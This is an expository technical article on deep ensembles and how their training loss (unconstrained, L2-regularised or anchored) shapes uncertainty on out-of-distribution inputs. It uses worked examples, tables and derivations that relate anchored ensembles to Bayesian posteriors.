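# Training objectives for deep ensembles and their uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

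## Deep ensembles and the uncertainty they report

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, each from a different random starting point. Users average the networks' outputs to get a prediction and use the disagreement among the networks to measure its uncertainty. The method is easy to adopt because it requires hardly any change to the networks themselves. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes ensembles as one of the two most popular approaches to uncertainty in deep learning. The other is Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over a network's parameters.

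Uncertainty estimates are useful mainly on unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the network's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a network trained to classify handwritten digits, a new handwritten 7 is in-distribution and a letter B is OOD. Because the network has no "letter" option, it must divide its probability for the B among the ten digits, and single networks tend to put too much on one. A useful ensemble would assign high probability to the correct digit for the 7 but spread its probability across the digits for the B. How well an ensemble does this depends partly on the loss its members minimise, which may leave their weights free, pull them towards zero, or pull each member's weights towards its own random point.

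### One network, then several

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training data. Training starts with random weights (random initialisation) and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step usually uses a small random batch of training examples.

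The loss of a neural network has many local minima, and the random initialization and the random order of the examples determine which one a training run reaches. Two runs can fit the training data about equally well with quite different weights, and may make different predictions on new inputs. A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks, called members, each trained in a separate run.

### Combining the members' predictions

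In regression the task is to predict a number. Suppose member $m$ outputs two values for an input $x$: a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, its estimate of how far real outcomes scatter around the mean. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, and its total variance has two parts:

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{noise variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{variance between members}}$$

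If three members predict 2, 3 and 4, each with noise variance 0.5, the ensemble predicts 3, the variance between members is 0.667 and the total variance is 1.167. Some authors divide the sum of squared deviations by $M-1$ instead of $M$, as is usual when estimating a variance from a sample. With five members, dividing by $M-1$ makes the variance between members 25% larger, so published variances from small ensembles are comparable only if they use the same divisor.

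The split matters because the two parts call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes, so more data would not reduce it. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. After two tosses of a bent coin, its bias is still largely unknown, but a thousand more would settle it. The noise variance is meant to estimate the aleatoric part and the variance between members the epistemic part, but the match is loose. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) worked with engineering simulations that always give the same output for the same input, and so contain no noise. A learned noise term in one of their models (a Gaussian process model, not an ensemble) still came out above zero, because it absorbed errors that the model could not remove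 by fitting.

In classification the members output probabilities, and the ensemble averages them class by class:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}(x)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ classes share it equally. Applied to the average, it gives the predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$. Subtracting the members' own average entropy leaves the mutual information, the part due to disagreement:

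$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Two ensembles of three members, facing a choice between two classes, show why both numbers are needed.

| | Members that disagree | Members that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Member predictions | (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5), three times |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean member entropy | 0.448 | 0.693 |
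| Mutual information | 0.245 | 0 |

The averaged probabilities alone cannot distinguish these ensembles. The agreeing members might have been given a smudged digit that really could be a 4 or a 9, in which case their uncertainty is aleatoric. The disagreeing members have learned different rules, which the training data did not force to agree, so the uncertainty is epistemic. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) measure disagreement by summing each member's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions). This sum is exactly $M$ times the mutual information, or 0.736 for the disagreeing ensemble.

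Mutual information is never negative, because averaging the members' predictions either spreads the probabilities out or leaves them unchanged. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence only when the members do not all share it. If all three members give (0.99, 0.01) to an input unlike their training data, the average is also (0.99, 0.01), so predictive entropy is 0.056 and mutual information is zero.

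### Priors, posteriors and Gaussian processes

Bayesian statistics offers a standard for judging the uncertainty that an ensemble reports. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data are observed. The posterior is the distribution after updating on the data with Bayes' rule, and it is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data given the weights. For example, if the model is $y = wx$ plus normal noise of variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then observing $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ gives a normal posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5.

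The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the weight with the highest posterior probability. Here it is $w = 1$, halfway between the prior's 0 and the data's 2. A MAP estimate is a single point and carries no uncertainty. A full Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, so it keeps the variance of 0.5. The model multiplies this variance by $x^2$, so the epistemic variance of the prediction grows from 0.5 at the observed input $x = 1$ to 50 at $x = 10$.

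Nobody can compute the exact posterior for networks of realistic size, so researchers use a related object, the Gaussian process (GP), as a reference. A GP is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and one noiseless observation, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$, the exact prediction at $x$ has mean $e^{-x^2/2}$ and variance $1-e^{-x^2}$. The variance is zero at $x = 0$. At $x = 3$ the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.9999, almost equal to the prior variance of 1.

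Bayesian neural networks converge to Gaussian processes (GPs) as their layer width approaches infinity. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020) therefore use the corresponding GP as ground truth to evaluate ensembles of wide networks on small problems.

### From the bootstrap to the 2017 recipe

Estimating uncertainty from several networks is an older idea than deep learning. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, applied the bootstrap to neural networks by resampling the training set with replacement and seeing how much the fitted network changed. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared bootstrap methods with formula-based estimators and found that the bootstrap methods performed best, partly because they captured the variability due to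 starting weights.

Heskes (1996), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, used a formula close to the modern one for regression. He trained 25 small networks on bootstrap samples of 50 data points, took the variance between their predictions as the uncertainty of the fitted curve, and added a separately estimated noise variance to get an interval for new observations. On his synthetic problem, intervals designed to contain 68% of new points contained 65%. Intervals from a simpler method that ignored the variance between networks contained 58%, though Heskes attributed the gap mainly to his other improvement, estimating the noise from points each network had not trained on. The benefit of including the between-network variance was clearer in the shape of the intervals, which widened steadily beyond the range of the data and were also wider in the middle of the range, where he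 had made data scarce.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, brought the approach to deep networks in a paper that appeared online in December 2016 and at a conference in 2017. Their recipe is short:

1. Use a proper scoring rule as the loss, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is one. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers is the same thing.
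2. Start $M$ networks from different random weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each on the entire training set, with the examples in a random order of its own.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples: copies of the training inputs, shifted by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

For regression, step 1 requires each member to output a variance as well as a mean. On a toy curve with 20 noisy points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this better than the common shortcut of training five networks on squared error alone and taking the variance of their predictions. Their published algorithm has no penalty on the weights, but they note that fitting the mean and variance this way might overfit, and suggest exploring a prior and MAP estimation.

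Step 3 drops the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct training points, and deep networks do better with more data; in the DeepMind experiments, resampling made results worse. However, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out that a fitted estimate varies both because the data could have come out differently and because the optimisation is random. Differences between members that share one training set reflect only the randomness of the optimisation. Without the bootstrap, the starting weights, which Tibshirani had credited in part, had to supply all the variation between members.

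Deep ensembles estimated uncertainty rather well in the tests of the time. Going from one network to five on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.959 to 0.809. Using ten networks reduced them only slightly further, to 18.7% and 0.789. To test out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the DeepMind group trained networks on the MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. Predictive entropy on the letters rose as networks were added, and much faster than with MC dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network at prediction time. Averaging tends to raise entropy on any input, so the more informative result is that entropy stayed low on digits. Among the letters, the networks agreed most on I, which looks like a 1.

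Deep ensembles have held up better than most methods from that period. For the benchmark in their software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on ImageNet and measured how well each method's epistemic uncertainty separated familiar pictures from very different ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Deep ensembles were among the methods that clearly beat a single network on this task, but the single network was highly competitive at picking out likely mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

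### What the method assumes

Using disagreement between ensemble members as a measure of uncertainty assumes that they agree where there are training data and differ elsewhere. Agreement at the training points is easy to believe, since the loss pushes every member towards the same answers there, but the loss has no term that makes them differ on other inputs. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018) described the case for expecting them to differ there as more intuitive than analytical.

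Heskes wrote that even a somewhat inaccurate between-network variance ensures that one never severely overestimates accuracy in regions without data. Gal (2016) gave a counterexample in *The Language of Uncertainty*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis. In it, each member is a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output is a sum of bumps that die away with distance from their centres. Such a network predicts the mean of a GP like the one above, which is zero far from the data. Every member therefore predicts zero there, so the variance between members is zero where the GP's own variance is largest.

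Gal's example disproves the guarantee, but we can't use it to predict how deep ensembles behave in practice, because their members are seldom RBF networks. The most common networks, built from units that output either zero or a linear function of their input, usually continue in straight lines beyond the data, and the slopes can differ between members. Gal proposed using members that output their own uncertainty and including it in the ensemble's uncertainty. This works when the members are GPs, because a GP's variance grows away from the data by construction. The members of the 2017 recipe also output a variance, but this is a learned function fitted only where there are data, so it may be small elsewhere.

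The one-weight model shows the same failure more simply. Without a prior, the loss is $(2-w)^2$, and gradient descent ends at $w = 2$ from every starting point. A thousand members would all predict 20 at $x = 10$, with zero variance, whereas the Bayesian answer has an epistemic variance of 50. Deep ensembles avoid complete collapse because a deep network's loss has many minima. The method's theory does not establish whether the networks at those minima differ enough at the inputs that matter. Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA still made this point in August 2026, writing that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so its value for detecting unfamiliar ones has to be checked by experiment.

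Pearce and colleagues (2018) trace the weakness to training, which moves the weights towards whatever fits the data. The ordinary loss has no term that ties the weights to their starting distribution, so by the end they may keep no trace of it. Even if the random starting weights are regarded as draws from a prior, the trained networks may therefore not be draws from the posterior.

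## The unconstrained, regularised and anchored losses

Ordinary training breaks the link to a prior. A penalty on the weights can keep that link, but the usual penalty pulls every member towards the same point, which tends to remove the disagreement an ensemble needs. In 2018, Pearce and colleagues described this as a dilemma, since the networks may overfit without a penalty but may end up too similar with one. They kept the penalty but used it to pull each member towards its own random point.

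### One formula for three losses

Let $\theta_j$ be the list of all the weights of member $j$, $y$ the $N$ training targets, and $\hat y_j$ the member's predictions of them. For regression, Pearce and colleagues write the loss of member $j$ as

$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\lVert y-\hat y_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\bigl\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(\theta_j-\theta_{\text{anc},j})\bigr\rVert^2$$

The double bars with a square mean "add up the squares", so the first term is the mean squared error. The second is the penalty. $\theta_{\text{anc},j}$ is the anchor point, a fixed list of values towards which the penalty pulls the weights, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix holding a penalty strength $\gamma_i$ for each weight $i$. Written out, the penalty is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i(\theta_{j,i}-\theta_{\text{anc},j,i})^2$. Three choices of $\Gamma$ and $\theta_{\text{anc},j}$ give three losses:

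- **Unconstrained loss:** $\Gamma = 0$, so only the fit to the data counts.
- **Regularised loss:** $\Gamma$ is positive and the anchor point is zero for every member. This is ordinary L2 regularisation.
- **Anchored loss:** $\Gamma$ is positive and each member has its own anchor point, drawn at random from the prior before training and then left alone.

In the 2018 version of the method a member's anchor point was simply its starting weights. The 2020 version draws the two separately.

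The penalty strengths come from the MAP estimate. Suppose the targets have normal noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and weight $i$ has a normal prior with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2$. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\epsilon^2}\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\sum_i\frac{(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2}$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma_\epsilon^2/N$ gives the loss above, with $\gamma_i=\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2$ and the anchor point in place of the prior mean. Noisy data and a narrow prior both make the penalty stronger. The penalty matters less as data accumulate, because the sum of squared errors grows with the number of training points while the sum in the penalty does not.

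For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error:

$$\text{Loss}_j = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_{n,c}\ln \hat y_{n,c,j} + \frac{1}{N}\bigl\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(\theta_j-\theta_{\text{anc},j})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $y_{n,c}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{n,c,j}$ is the probability that member $j$ assigns to that class. There is no noise variance to multiply by, so $\gamma_i = 1/(2\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2)$. Pearce and colleagues mistakenly write in their main text that one normally maximises cross-entropy, but they correctly minimise it in their appendix.

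### A weight that the data leave free

The three losses differ most clearly on a weight that has no effect on the training error. In the linear model $\hat y=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, the weight $\theta_2$ has no effect if all 100 training points have $x_2=0$. We assume that $x_1^2$ averages 1 and that the noise variance and both prior variances are 1, so $\gamma=1$ for both weights in the regularised and anchored losses.

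The gradient of the data-fitting term with respect to $\theta_2$ is $-\frac{2}{N}\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)\,x_{n,2}$. Every $x_{n,2}$ is zero, so this gradient is zero at every step of gradient descent, and only the penalty can move $\theta_2$.

The unconstrained loss has no penalty, so each member's $\theta_2$ stays at its random starting value. If the starting values have variance 0.25, this weight contributes $2^2\times0.25=1$ to the variance between members at a test input with $x_2=2$. Under the regularised loss, $\theta_2$ shrinks to zero in every member and contributes nothing. Under the anchored loss, $\theta_2$ moves to the member's anchor point. The anchor points have variance 1, so the weight contributes $2^2\times1=4$. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting variances.

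| Loss | Starting variance 0.01 | Starting variance 0.25 | Starting variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.04 | 1 | 4 |
| Regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Bayesian answer is also 4, because the training points carry no information about $\theta_2$ and its posterior is therefore the same as its prior. The unconstrained ensemble gives 4 only when the starting variance equals the prior variance. People usually choose starting variances to make training stable, so the spread that remains is a side effect of that choice. The anchored spread follows from an explicit prior. That prior may be poor (a prior variance of 9 would make the contribution 36), but users can inspect and dispute it.

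All three losses give the desired result for the other weight, $\theta_1$. Unconstrained members all reach the least-squares value, and regularised members all reach a value about 1% closer to zero. An anchored member ends at $(\sum_n x_{n,1}y_n+a_1)/101$, where $a_1$ is its anchor value for $\theta_1$. The random anchors therefore add a variance of only $1/101^2$, or about 0.0001, at $x_1=1$, so anchored members learn nearly the same effect for $x_1$, even though the effects they learn for $x_2$ vary widely.

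These figures assume that training converges, which can take a long time for a weight that only the penalty moves. With a learning rate of 0.01, each gradient step removes just 0.02% of the gap between $\theta_2$ and its target. After 1,000 steps, $\theta_1$ has settled but 82% of the gap in $\theta_2$ remains. The regularised ensemble would still have a variance of 0.67, and the anchored ensemble, if its starting weights are separate from its anchor points, only 0.80. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the two losses have nearly the same effect. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, close the gap much sooner.

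Real networks contain many weights like $\theta_2$. Pearce and colleagues call them extrapolation parameters, and give the example of digit images whose corner pixels are zero throughout the training set. The first-layer weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, but they affect the prediction for a test image with ink in the corner. Another example is the outgoing weight of a hidden unit that outputs zero for all the training data. This weight has no effect on the training error, but it affects the prediction when a test input activates the unit.

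### Why regularised members still differ

In the linear model, the regularised loss has a single minimum, so the ensemble members become identical. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the penalty does not remove them. The penalty depends only on how far the weights are from zero, so it does not favour either of two equally good solutions at the same distance.

Some of these minima represent the same function, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights but does not change any prediction. To find out whether separate runs reach different functions, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared both the weights and the predictions of trained networks. The networks were convolutional, the standard type for images, and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The weight vectors from two starting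 points were almost at right angles, but this is weak evidence of different functions, since the same would be true of many pairs that differ only by swapped units. The stronger evidence is that the networks gave different class labels to a substantial share of the images, while successive snapshots from a single run mostly agreed.

Fort and colleagues also tried to get diversity with less computation by varying the weights of one trained network. They used dropout, moved the weights in random directions, and sampled from normal distributions fitted to weights from the last part of training. The resulting networks could be far from the original in weight space but made similar predictions. At a given accuracy, independently trained networks differed more in their predictions than these variants did, and the gap was larger on harder data sets and with stronger networks.

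Later work has kept this picture of separate solutions but refined it. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensemble members as reliably converging to different basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss on the straight line between them. It also cites a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that two runs can end up in the same basin, despite seeing the examples in different orders, if they share the early part of training. Reordering the examples may therefore not separate ensemble members the way independent starting weights do. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), however, reviews studies that found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks. Fort and colleagues point to earlier evidence that predictions change considerably along such paths, so two connected solutions can still be different functions.

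Regularised members keep some of this diversity, as an experiment by Pearce and colleagues confirms. They trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. A single regularised network gave some class a probability of at least 90% on 16.0% of the digits, while an ensemble of five did so on 7.2%. The five must have differed, because averaging the predictions of identical networks would not have changed the figure.

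The regularised loss pulls weights like $\theta_2$ to zero in every member, so no member responds to ink in the corner of the image. Members may still disagree because they learned different rules for the pixels that varied in the training data. How much these rules differ depends on the architecture, the data and the optimiser rather than on a prior, and nobody can calculate it in advance for a realistic network.

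### Saturation in classification

So far the unconstrained loss has had a finite minimiser, as it normally does in regression, but in classification it often has none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that linear regression has a set of finite solutions, whereas linear classification of separable data has no finite minimiser. Data are separable if some setting of the model classifies every training example correctly.

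A model with one weight shows what happens. Let the probability of class A be $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and let there be two training points, one at $x=1$ in class A and one at $x=-1$ in class B. The mean cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, which falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing $w$, though ever more slowly. Starting from $w=0$ with very small steps, and measuring training time as the number of steps times the learning rate:

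| Training time | $w$ | Probability of A at $x=1$ | Probability of A at $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.908 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The last column shows overconfidence at $x=0.5$, which lies between the two training points and nearer to the class boundary than either. The data do not justify 99.9% confidence in its class, and its probability rises only because training continues. This kind of overconfidence can therefore occur even for inputs close to the training data.

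The same holds for deep networks. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the weights and biases of its last layer by 1.1 increases the correct class's lead over each other class by 10% on every example, which lowers the loss. No finite setting of the weights and biases can then minimise the loss. Fort and colleagues saw this growth in one of their convolutional networks, whose weights moved away from zero during training, and attributed it to the cross-entropy loss.

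When the members of an ensemble are unconstrained linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, they also converge on the same boundary, and their predictions become more and more confident. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that in linear classification the weights grow without limit while their direction settles on the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) stresses that this direction does not depend on the starting weights, given a small enough step size. The result is specific to gradient descent, and optimisers such as Adam can settle on a different direction.

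Suppose the two-point problem has a second input that is zero in training, with a free weight $\theta_2$ and starting values of variance 0.25 as before. At the test input $(1,2)$ the score is $\theta_1+2\theta_2$. The term $2\theta_2$ still varies between members with a standard deviation of 1, as in regression, but $\theta_1$ reaches 9.2 after a training time of 10,000. A member would predict class B only if its $\theta_2$ started more than nine standard deviations below zero. The accidental diversity remains in the weights but has almost no effect on the probabilities, except at inputs where $x_1$ is close to zero.

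Either penalty stops $w$ from growing indefinitely. With a prior variance of 1, the two-point problem has $\gamma=0.5$ and the penalty is $0.25(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is the anchor value. The regularised loss sets $a=0$ and has its minimum at $w=0.67$, which gives class A a probability of 0.66 at $x=1$ and 0.58 at $x=0.5$. These probabilities are reasonable after two observations, but they are the same for every member. Anchored members with $a=-2$, 0 and 1 end at $w=-0.67$, 0.67 and 1.40, so their probabilities at $x=1$ are 0.34, 0.66 and 0.80. The anchor at $-2$ is extreme enough to outweigh two data points, but it would not outweigh a hundred.

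### Confidence far from the data

Penalties keep the weights finite, but a network with finite weights can still be highly confident on inputs far from the training data. The most common networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), so their outputs eventually change linearly as an input moves away in a fixed direction. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, as a result, such classifiers become almost certain of some class along nearly every direction.

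The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Follow a straight line outwards from the origin. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each score rises or falls at a constant rate.
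3. The class whose score rises fastest pulls further and further ahead of the others, and the softmax function turns a growing lead into a probability approaching 1.

If the two highest class scores start equal and rise at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of distance, the class with the faster-rising score has a probability of 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 50. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in a region.

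The theorem applies to all three losses because it concerns the kind of function a network computes, not how the network was trained. A penalty can make the slopes smaller, which pushes the overconfident zone further out, but it cannot change the limit. Hein and colleagues note that weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, is known to reduce overconfidence, and they used it in all their own models. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfident classifiers, cannot change the limit either, because the top score's lead over the others still grows after the division.

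The theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move outwards indefinitely. It is more relevant to measurements without a natural limit. For images it describes a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure its strength.

Hein and colleagues also prove an opposite result for RBF networks like those in Gal's counterexample. In a classifier, scores that all decay to zero give every class equal probability, which is desirable on an unfamiliar input. In regression, the same decay left no variance between members. Whether a behaviour far from the data is safe therefore depends on how uncertainty is computed from the ensemble's outputs.

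The theorem is about single networks, but it applies to each member of an ensemble. Far enough away, each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's average is close to the fraction of members predicting each class. If three of five members predict one class and two predict another, the average is (0.6, 0.4), with a predictive entropy of 0.67 nats, almost all of it mutual information. Averaging lowers confidence only where members predict different classes, but one disagreeing member out of five is enough to reduce the top probability to 0.8.

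The two-point problem illustrates this at $x=10$. Every regularised member gives class A a probability of 0.999, so their average is also 0.999. The three anchored members give 0.001, 0.999 and almost exactly 1, which average to 0.67. Each anchored member's prediction is confident even though the input is ten times further out than the training data, so the ensemble's uncertainty comes entirely from the spread of the anchor points.

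In regression, straight-line behaviour is less of a problem. The predictions of members with different slopes move apart in proportion to distance, so the variance between them grows with the square of the distance, as the Bayesian variance did in the one-weight model. The loss still matters because it influences how much the slopes differ.

### The three losses on toy problems

Pearce and colleagues compared the three losses on a problem small enough to plot. They took 20 evenly spaced points between $-1.5$ and 1.5 on the curve $y=\sin(2x)$ and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They also lowered the rightmost point by 0.4 to make it a slight outlier. For each loss, they trained ten networks for 2,000 epochs, each with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. They used the corresponding Gaussian process as the reference.

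- The unconstrained ensemble had diverse members but overfitted the data, and its spread had no connection to a prior.
- The regularised ensemble did poorly because its members were drawn towards a single solution, which left too little diversity.
- The anchored ensemble produced a mean and a spread very close to those of the Gaussian process.

The penalty that caused the collapse was small, but it was enough because nothing in the data opposed it. The assumed noise variance was 0.08 and the prior variance of the first-layer weights was 10, so $\gamma$ was 0.008 for each of those weights. The penalty is divided by the number of data points, which was 20, so moving one of those weights by one unit from zero added only 0.0004 to the loss.

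Pearce and colleagues ran a similar comparison for classification, with 30 points in clusters. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method of drawing samples from the posterior, as the reference, and again judged the anchored ensemble the closest match. Both comparisons were made by eye from plots, each with one small data set, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how large its effect is elsewhere. The same group saw a similar but less extreme pattern on real images and text, which fits the evidence that deep networks have many minima.

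Their browser demonstration, *Bayesian Ensembles*, lets a reader repeat the exercise with five networks of 50 hidden units, adding data points by clicking and switching between the losses. According to an accompanying note, the unconstrained ensemble overfits when the user chooses a low prior variance and a high noise variance. These settings describe a smooth curve with very noisy observations, but $\Gamma=0$ removes both variances from the loss, so the unconstrained networks fit the noise whatever the user has assumed about it.

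In a later example, the unconstrained loss fails in the other direction, giving too little uncertainty. Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, placed 25 noisy points in one stretch of a curve and five in another, with a gap between them. They trained 40 networks without a penalty, each with four hidden layers of 20 units. Each network had its own starting weights and its own resampled data, but the ensemble still showed little uncertainty in the gap or beyond the data. Anchored ensembles showed more. Their uncertainty in the gap was high with a prior that allowed rapidly varying curves, and lower with one that allowed only slowly varying curves.

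Pearce and colleagues found plenty of diversity between unconstrained networks, while Ghorbanian and colleagues found too little. These results are compatible, since the problems and architectures differed and neither group chose how much spread the unconstrained loss would leave. The 2024 example is not a clean test of the penalty, because its anchor points came not from simple random draws but from networks that Ghorbanian and colleagues had first trained to fit curves from the chosen prior. The anchored ensembles therefore started with information about the likely shape of the answer that the unpenalised ensemble lacked.

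## When the spread of an ensemble matches Bayesian uncertainty

On toy problems, an anchored ensemble's spread looked much like that of a Bayesian posterior, but a plot cannot show whether the match is exact. Pearce and colleagues also analysed a simplified case algebraically and found that anchored members are centred correctly. Their spread is correct for weights that the training data leave completely free, but too small for weights that the data partly determine.

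### Randomised MAP sampling

Computing a MAP estimate again with the same data and the same prior normally gives the same answer. Randomised MAP sampling makes the answers vary by putting noise into the loss:

1. Draw random noise and add it to the training targets, to the point towards which the penalty pulls the weights, or to both.
2. Minimise the noisy loss, which gives one MAP estimate.
3. Repeat with fresh noise for every member.
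4. Treat the resulting estimates as samples from the posterior.

If the noise has the right distribution, the estimates follow the posterior distribution, and each one takes about as much computation as an ordinary training run. Researchers had used versions of this idea since at least 2007, for example to fit models of fluid flow. Most started from linear regression and added noise to both the targets and the penalty, whereas anchoring adds noise only to the penalty. Pearce and colleagues also derived anchoring from the distribution of the weights rather than of the targets, which let them apply it to classification.

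### How far apart the anchor points should be

The likelihood is the probability of the training data given the weights. Suppose that, as a function of the weights, it has the shape of a normal distribution. Its mean $\mu_\text{like}$ is the best-fitting list of weights, and its covariance $\Sigma_\text{like}$ describes how loosely the data determine them. (A covariance matrix holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how pairs of weights vary together.) If the prior is normal with covariance $\Sigma_\text{prior}$, so is the posterior, and its covariance is

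$$\Sigma_\text{post} = \left(\Sigma_\text{prior}^{-1}+\Sigma_\text{like}^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

A member with anchor point $\theta_\text{anc}$ ends at a weighted average of the best-fitting weights and its anchor point:

$$\theta_\text{MAP} = \Sigma_\text{post}\Sigma_\text{like}^{-1}\mu_\text{like} + \Sigma_\text{post}\Sigma_\text{prior}^{-1}\theta_\text{anc}$$

Only $\theta_\text{anc}$ differs between members. If the anchor points have covariance $\Sigma_\text{anc}$, the members have covariance $\Sigma_\text{post}\Sigma_\text{prior}^{-1}\Sigma_\text{anc}\Sigma_\text{prior}^{-1}\Sigma_\text{post}$. Setting this equal to $\Sigma_\text{post}$ and solving gives the anchor covariance that reproduces the posterior exactly:

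$$\Sigma_\text{anc} = \Sigma_\text{prior}+\Sigma_\text{prior}\Sigma_\text{like}^{-1}\Sigma_\text{prior}$$

The anchor points should therefore be further apart than draws from the prior. Nobody knows $\Sigma_\text{like}$ for a neural network in advance, so Pearce and colleagues drop the second term and draw the anchor points from the prior. The members then have the correct mean, but their covariance is

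$$\Sigma_\text{post}\,\Sigma_\text{prior}^{-1}\,\Sigma_\text{post}$$

This is the formula that their appendix derives. The main text misprints it, with an inverse on the first $\Sigma_\text{post}$.

### The calculation for one weight

The weight $\theta_1$ in the linear model of the previous section shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are now only four observations, all at $x_1=1$, and the noise variance and prior variance are both 1. The prior has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1 and each observation adds 1, so the posterior has precision 5 and variance 0.2.

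Let $S$ be the sum of the four targets and $a$ a member's anchor value. The member minimises $\sum_n(y_n-\theta_1)^2+(\theta_1-a)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta_1=S+a$, so the member ends at $(S+a)/5$. The other losses work the same way:

| Method | Member's final value | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | $S/4$ | 0 |
| Regularised | $S/5$ | 0 |
| Anchored, anchors from the prior | $(S+a)/5$ | $1/25=0.04$ |
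| Anchored, anchor variance 5 | $(S+a)/5$ | $5/25=0.2$ |
| Anchored, noisy targets | $(S+e+a)/5$ | $(4+1)/25=0.2$ |

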